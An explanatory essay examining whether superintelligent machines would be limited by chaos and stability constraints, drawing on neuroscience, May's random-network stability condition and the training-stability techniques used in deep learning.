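*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines might be hardly more capable than people, because it assumes that the main purpose of thinking is prediction and planning. This doesn't follow, because people often succeed by correcting errors instead of predicting far ahead. A cyclist can't predict every wobble a minute in advance but can steer against each one as it comes. Every new observation resets δ to a small value. A machine that could watch the pinball and nudge it after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead, and speed is very useful for that.

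A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, a forum version of Heninger's article, objected that the article never shows the upper limit of a player's skill, even for humans. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos limits prediction but argues that a machine could still outsmart humanity.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* acknowledges that a small advantage can be enough. A trader who could predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than everyone else could dominate it. The paper also argues that neural networks reach a point where more data and computing no longer help, but language models have since kept improving at scales far beyond those of its examples.

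Chaos probably rules out predicting the weather on a particular day next year, or every decision a particular person will make over the next decade. Most science and engineering doesn't require such forecasts. A mathematical proof involves no measurements, and engineers usually design bridges and aircraft so that small disturbances die away instead of growing.

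## Stability, speed and size in brains and networks

Small disturbances have to die away in brains too. If neurons excite one another too strongly, activity spreads out of control, as in an epileptic seizure. If they excite one another too weakly, signals fade before they have any effect. Several biological mechanisms keep brains stable, meaning that they return to their previous state or pattern of activity after a disturbance.

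This suggests an objection to Kurzweil's comparison that doesn't depend on chaos or on whether a computer can simulate a brain:

1. A brain thinks properly only while its activity stays within a working range.
2. Non-linear feedback among its cells keeps it there, and this feedback suits the speed and size that the brain already has.
3. Running the whole brain faster would only take it through the same states sooner, while speeding up some of its parts or adding neurons could push it out of its range.
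4. So neither more speed nor more size need produce a better mind.

This objection is a reconstruction, because the critics who come closest to it each leave part of it out. In Awret's summaries of the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, Greenfield calls the brain non-computational, and the AI researcher Francis Heylighen calls it inseparable from its immediate environment, but neither summary mentions stability. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument, which *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* examines, is about non-linearity and prediction. It starts from the fact that many changing systems are difficult or impossible to model accurately. Dresp-Langley (2023), in *Artificial Consciousness*, comes nearest to the point about stability, noting that the brain forms "stable representations despite an incommensurable amount of variability in input data". But Dresp-Langley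 uses this to argue that machines are unlikely to be conscious, not that faster machines would be no smarter.

### How brains stay in range

Most neurons in the cortex are excitatory, so their spikes raise the voltage of the cells they connect to. The others are inhibitory and lower it. Suppose a neuron receives 100 excitatory spikes in a fiftieth of a second, and each raises its voltage by half a millivolt. The total would be 50 millivolts, far more than the 15 needed to reach threshold, and the neuron would fire almost constantly. If 100 equally strong inhibitory spikes arrive in the same period, the average effect is zero. The voltage still varies randomly by about 0.5 × √200, or 7 millivolts, so the neuron fires only when excitation happens to well exceed inhibition. Drugs that block inhibition can cause seizures.

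Neurons also regulate their own firing over longer periods. Turrigiano, Leslie and colleagues (1998), in *Activity-dependent scaling of quantal amplitude in neocortical neurons*, grew rat neurons in a dish and blocked inhibition. The cells fired much more at first, but after two days they had returned to near their normal rate because their excitatory synapses had weakened. When the researchers silenced the cells instead, the synapses grew stronger. Each neuron multiplied the strength of all its synapses by roughly the same factor, so a synapse three times as strong as its neighbour stayed about three times as strong. This process, called homeostatic scaling, can therefore adjust a neuron's activity without erasing the learned differences between its synapses.

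The settings don't have to be exact. A small circuit in the lobster's nervous system produces a steady rhythm that moves food through the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different neurons and synapse strengths. About 450,000 versions, or 2 percent, met strict criteria based on recordings from real animals. Some of these produced almost indistinguishable rhythms from very different settings. This weakens the objection's second premise, because many different settings can produce a working circuit, although settings picked at random would usually fail.

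### The critical-brain hypothesis

Some neuroscientists think that brains operate near the border between fading and runaway activity. Let m be the average number of further spikes that one spike causes directly. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the original spike, is

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m).

That is 2 spikes if m = 0.5 and 50 if m = 0.98. If m is above 1, activity can keep growing until something stops it. According to the critical-brain hypothesis, m is at or very near 1.

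*Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits* (Beggs and Plenz, 2003) found evidence for this in slices of rat cortex. Bursts of activity ten times larger were about 32 times rarer, as theory predicts at m = 1. But *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (Touboul and Destexhe, 2017) showed that networks away from any critical point can produce similar statistics. *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (Wilting and Priesemann, 2018) estimated m at about 0.98 in living animals, using a method that allows for the many neurons researchers can't record. Brains may therefore stay close to the border but on the safe side of it.

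A brain might benefit from being close to instability, because its network would keep a trace of recent events for longer. Half of a disturbance remains after 34 steps when m = 0.98, but after only one step when m = 0.5. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) and *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks* (2012) both cite earlier work which found that networks process information best near a related border, the onset of chaos. The most stable network clearly isn't always the most useful one, though which is best presumably depends on the task.

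### Speeding up everything

A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of stronger connections. Let x be how far a group of neurons is above or below its resting activity. Suppose this activity fades by itself, but the neurons also excite one another:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(gx).

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so the excitation levels off when activity is high. The gain g measures how strongly the group responds to its own activity. Near zero, tanh(gx) is almost equal to gx, which gives

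dx/dt ≈ (g − 1)x.

A small disturbance dies away when g = 0.9, but when g = 1.1 it grows until the levelling-off stops it, and the group settles at about 0.5 or −0.5 instead of returning to rest. The behaviour changes at g = 1. A point like this, where a small change in a parameter alters the kind of behaviour a system shows, is called a bifurcation.

Now suppose everything in a system runs k times faster. Whatever its equation was, dx/dt = f(x) becomes

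dx/dt = k f(x).

If x(t) solves dx/dt = f(x), then x(kt) solves dx/dt = k f(x), so the faster system goes through the same states in less time. Its rest states are also the same, because k f(x) is zero wherever f(x) is. A small disturbance that grew or shrank as exp(λt) now does so as exp(kλt). Since k is positive, kλ has the same sign as λ, and each rest state keeps its stability or instability. Speed alone therefore never causes a bifurcation. For example, speeding up a brain prone to seizures would make them happen sooner but wouldn't prevent them.

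Warming a cold-blooded animal speeds up its nervous system, which provides a partial test of what speed alone can do. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise temperature compensation of phase in a rhythmic motor pattern*, warmed the crab's version of the stomach circuit from 7 to 23°C. Its rhythm became about four times faster, but its neurons kept firing in the same order with almost the same relative timing, so the faster circuit did nothing new. In the researchers' computer models, relative timing was easier to preserve when the different electrical currents sped up by similar amounts.

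### Speeding up one part

The result is different if only one part gets faster. Suppose x is the activity of a brain circuit that excites itself, and y is the response of a body that pushes back:

dx/dt = k(0.5x + y)

dy/dt = −x − y.

When x rises, y falls, which then pulls x down again. By itself, x would grow at the rate 0.5k, and y would fade at the rate 1. A two-part system like this returns to rest if the sum of these rates is negative,

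0.5k − 1 < 0,

and if a second quantity, the determinant, is positive. The determinant here is 0.5k, so the second condition always holds, and the rest state is stable for k below 2 and unstable above it. At the original speed, k = 1, the system swings back and forth but the swings shrink by about 22 percent per unit of time. At k = 3 they grow by 28 percent, because x gets too far ahead before y can respond. In a real system, something would eventually limit the swings, leaving a lasting oscillation like a tremor.

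People have the same trouble with a shower that takes ten seconds to warm up. If they turn the tap as fast as they can, they overshoot and scald themselves.

A very fast brain in an ordinary body might therefore control its movements badly. But the limit of 2 depends on how strongly the circuit excites itself. If we replace 0.5 with a smaller positive number a, the system is stable for k below 1/a, so with a = 0.05 the circuit could run almost 20 times faster. If the circuit damped itself instead, this model would be stable at any speed. A fast mind could also learn to wait for the body, as people learn to wait for the shower, though each of these solutions changes the program as well as its speed.

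Chalmers's reply to Heylighen suggests another solution. If intelligence depends on a body and a culture, he argues, engineers can put an AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural environment along with its brain. Simulating the environment would take more computing, but the brain and its surroundings could then speed up together, as in the simulated society Hutter imagines. According to Awret, Heylighen expects an AI confined to a virtual world to be much less capable. If Heylighen is right, the simulation could avoid instability but still give the mind too little to learn from.

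Differences in speed between parts can also help keep a system stable. Duthie (2018), in *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems*, generated a million random systems of each size from 2 to 50 parts and tested each system twice, once with all parts responding at the same rate and once with rates varying at random. Above 10 parts, more systems were stable with varied rates. Among the largest systems, nearly all those that were stable with varied rates were unstable with equal rates.

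Duthie warns that variation is "not stabilising per se", so making a given system's parts respond at different rates won't reliably stabilise it. Choosing the rates with a search that imitated natural selection worked much better, finding stable combinations up to ten thousand times as often as equal rates produced them. If evolution has tuned the relative speeds of a brain's parts in a similar way, speeding up only the spikes might disrupt that tuning. For example, homeostatic scaling that took two days might be far too slow for neurons that fired and learned a thousand times faster.

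### Making a network larger

In 1972, Robert May used a model to argue that complexity makes ecosystems less stable, contrary to the once widely held belief among ecologists that it makes them more stable. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes the model as something of a polemic. The model applies to any network of parts that affect one another, including neurons.

May imagined n units that would each return to rest at the rate 1 if left alone. He connected any two units with probability C, and gave the connections random strengths with an average of zero and a typical size of σ. Each unit then receives about nC influences, some pushing it up and others down. Because they partly cancel, their combined size grows only with the square root of their number, to σ√(nC). Roughly, the network returns to rest if its units' damping is stronger than this combined influence:

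σ√(nC) < 1.

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) derives the result more exactly. A small disturbance is a mixture of patterns, each growing or shrinking at its own rate. These rates come from the eigenvalues of the table of connections, which includes the damping. In a large random network, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred at −1 with a radius of σ√(nC), so the fastest-growing pattern has a rate of about σ√(nC) − 1. If this rate is negative, every small disturbance dies away.

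The table shows what happens when a network doubles in size.

| Units (n) | Average connections per unit (nC) | Typical strength (σ) | σ√(nC) | Rest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.90 | Stable |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.09 | 1.27 | Unstable |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.064 | 0.91 | Stable |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.90 | Stable |

In the first two rows C is 0.1, and the network becomes unstable at about 1,235 units. But the larger network is stable again if its connections are about 30 percent weaker, or if each unit keeps its original 100 connections. So May's result implies that a designer who adds neurons may also have to adjust the connections, but it doesn't set a maximum size for a brain.

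Real neurons seem to make this adjustment themselves. In *Synaptic scaling rule preserves excitatory–inhibitory balance and salient neuronal network dynamics*, Barral and Reyes (2016) grew networks of different densities in dishes and measured the strength of their synapses. Synaptic strength fell roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of connections per neuron. This rate keeps σ√(nC) constant. The result is strong evidence against the idea that the brain's feedback suits only one size, although the cultured networks did not have to support thought.

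### How structure keeps large networks stable

May knew that nature contains many large, stable systems, and wanted researchers to work out the "devious strategies of nature" that make them possible. One such strategy is to divide a system into groups. In his example, random communities of 12 species almost never returned to equilibrium, but 35 percent did when he arranged the same number of links into three separate blocks of four species.

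Another is for the units to oppose each other in pairs. Foxes reduce the number of rabbits, while rabbits increase the number of foxes. Allesina and Tang (2012) extended May's analysis to such pairs. As Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, explains, the condition for stability becomes

σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < 1,

where ρ is the correlation between the effects that two units have on each other. It is negative for predators and their prey. The unstable network of 2,000 units in the table would become stable if ρ were below about −0.21. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons can form similar pairs, because the first kind increases the activity of the second and the second reduces the activity of the first.

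Thorne uses a method from 1892, by the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which can prove that a particular system is stable without treating its connections as random. The idea is to find a quantity, a bit like energy, that always falls after a disturbance. Take two units with equal and opposite effects on each other:

dx/dt = −x − cy

dy/dt = cx − y.

Let V = x² + y², which measures the total disturbance. Then

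dV/dt = 2x(−x − cy) + 2y(cx − y) = −2V.

The terms with c cancel, so V shrinks at the same rate however strongly the two units affect each other. In Thorne's more general version, the system can become unstable only if the unbalanced part of the connections overcomes the units' damping. A large network with very strong connections can therefore be stable if most of them are balanced in this way. Thorne concludes that growth doesn't have to make systems unstable, so researchers should ask which structures keep them stable as they grow.

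Size may also improve one kind of stability and reduce another. In *Stability of large complex systems*, Hastings found that, with suitably scaled connections, more complex systems recover better from disturbances but have less structural stability, meaning small changes to the system itself are more likely to alter its behavior. If the same is true of brains, a very large one might cope well with a stray spike but be more sensitive to changes in its synapses, including those caused by learning.

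### When the rest state fails

May's model shows when a network stops returning to rest, but not what it does next. In *Chaos in random neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988) worked this out for a large network of non-linear units. Each unit has its own damping and an S-shaped response, like the group of neurons above, but receives input from all the other units through random connections. The connections weaken as 1/√n, where n is the number of units, so adding units doesn't change the result. As *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains, activity dies away if the gain times the scaled connection strength is below 1. Above 1, activity becomes chaotic but stays bounded, because each unit's response levels off.

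This threshold is the same as May's when every unit connects to every other. Changing the speed of the whole network doesn't make it cross the threshold, but relative speeds matter here too. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* reports a similar change in more realistic networks of spiking neurons if the synapses respond slowly compared with the typical time between spikes. Beyond the threshold, the neurons' firing rates vary chaotically.

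The threshold depends on the type of neurons. *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) found that a purely inhibitory network became chaotic at a gain of about 1.41, while one with some excitation did so at 1.21. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (Pazó, 2024) showed that with some response curves, fully developed chaos appears suddenly as the gain rises, while with the usual S-shaped curve it starts weakly. Two networks of the same size could therefore react very differently to the same small increase in connection strength.

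### How engineers keep large networks stable

Engineers face the same problem when they add layers to an artificial neural network. If each layer makes its signals 10 percent larger, 100 layers multiply them by nearly 14,000. If each layer makes them 10 percent smaller, only about one part in 38,000 of the original signal remains. The signals that carry corrections back through the network during training can grow or fade in the same way.

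One solution is to choose the starting weights, which are the strengths of the connections before training, to suit the number of inputs. Programmers give a unit with n inputs random weights of about 1/√n, or √(2/n) if the unit outputs zero when its total input is negative. These formulas contain the same square root as May's condition, for the same reason. Normalisation then keeps the signals in range as training changes the weights. A common version subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their spread. This is similar to homeostatic scaling, but it happens at every step instead of over two days.

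A third method is the residual connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output, so the layer has to learn only what to change. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a network with 56 layers and no residual connections made more mistakes than one with 20, even on the pictures it had trained on. The extra layers became useful only after the design changed to include these connections, and a network with 110 layers then did better than either.

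Today's language models use all three methods, but larger models and new designs can still make training unstable. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that some of the values that control attention grew past 1,000 in a trial run. For the full model, which has about a trillion parameters, its engineers shrank the weights that produce these values whenever the values passed 100. Training on 15.5 trillion tokens then finished without a sudden jump in loss.

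Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, another Chinese company, studied instability in residual connections themselves. In *mHC*, from December 2025, they tested a design that splits the residual path into several streams and lets the network learn how to mix them at each layer. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the repeated mixing could amplify signals up to about 3,000-fold, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps. They then required each mixture to be a kind of average, which can't amplify the signals overall. The largest amplification fell to about 1.6-fold, and training became stable.

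A faster computer wouldn't have prevented the jump in loss, only reached it sooner.

Programmers can try to speed up training in another way, by making each adjustment larger, but this does affect stability. Suppose a parameter is a distance x from its best value, and each step subtracts ηx, where η is the step size. After one step, the distance is

(1 − η)x.

With η = 0.5, the distance halves with each step. With η = 1.9, the parameter overshoots but still gets 10 percent closer each time. With η = 2.1, it gets 10 percent further away each time, and training fails. The bifurcation is at η = 2. People might call both a faster chip and a larger η "faster learning", but only the larger η can make a stable training run unstable.

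### What a count of operations leaves out

Two random networks can need the same number of operations but behave differently. Suppose each has 1,000 units and about 100 connections per unit, with a typical connection strength of 0.09 in the first and 0.13 in the second. Both need about 100,000 multiplications per update, but σ√(nC) is 0.9 in the first and 1.3 in the second. After a disturbance, the first returns to rest, while the second can remain chaotically active if its units have the usual S-shaped response.

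The objection is therefore right that Kurzweil's count leaves out something a brain needs. But stability isn't enough for intelligence either. Dettmers describes brain simulations that start with random signals and settle into patterns resembling real recordings. This resemblance doesn't show what the signals mean or whether the model can recognise an apple.

The objection is a much weaker reason to think that larger minds wouldn't be better. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that bigger brains often serve bigger bodies, for example by controlling more muscle fibres. Yet the human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's and remains stable, and language models have gained abilities as they grew. In both cases, the connections had to suit the larger size. Only running an existing brain or program faster avoids that problem, but it doesn't bring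 the benefits of a larger network.
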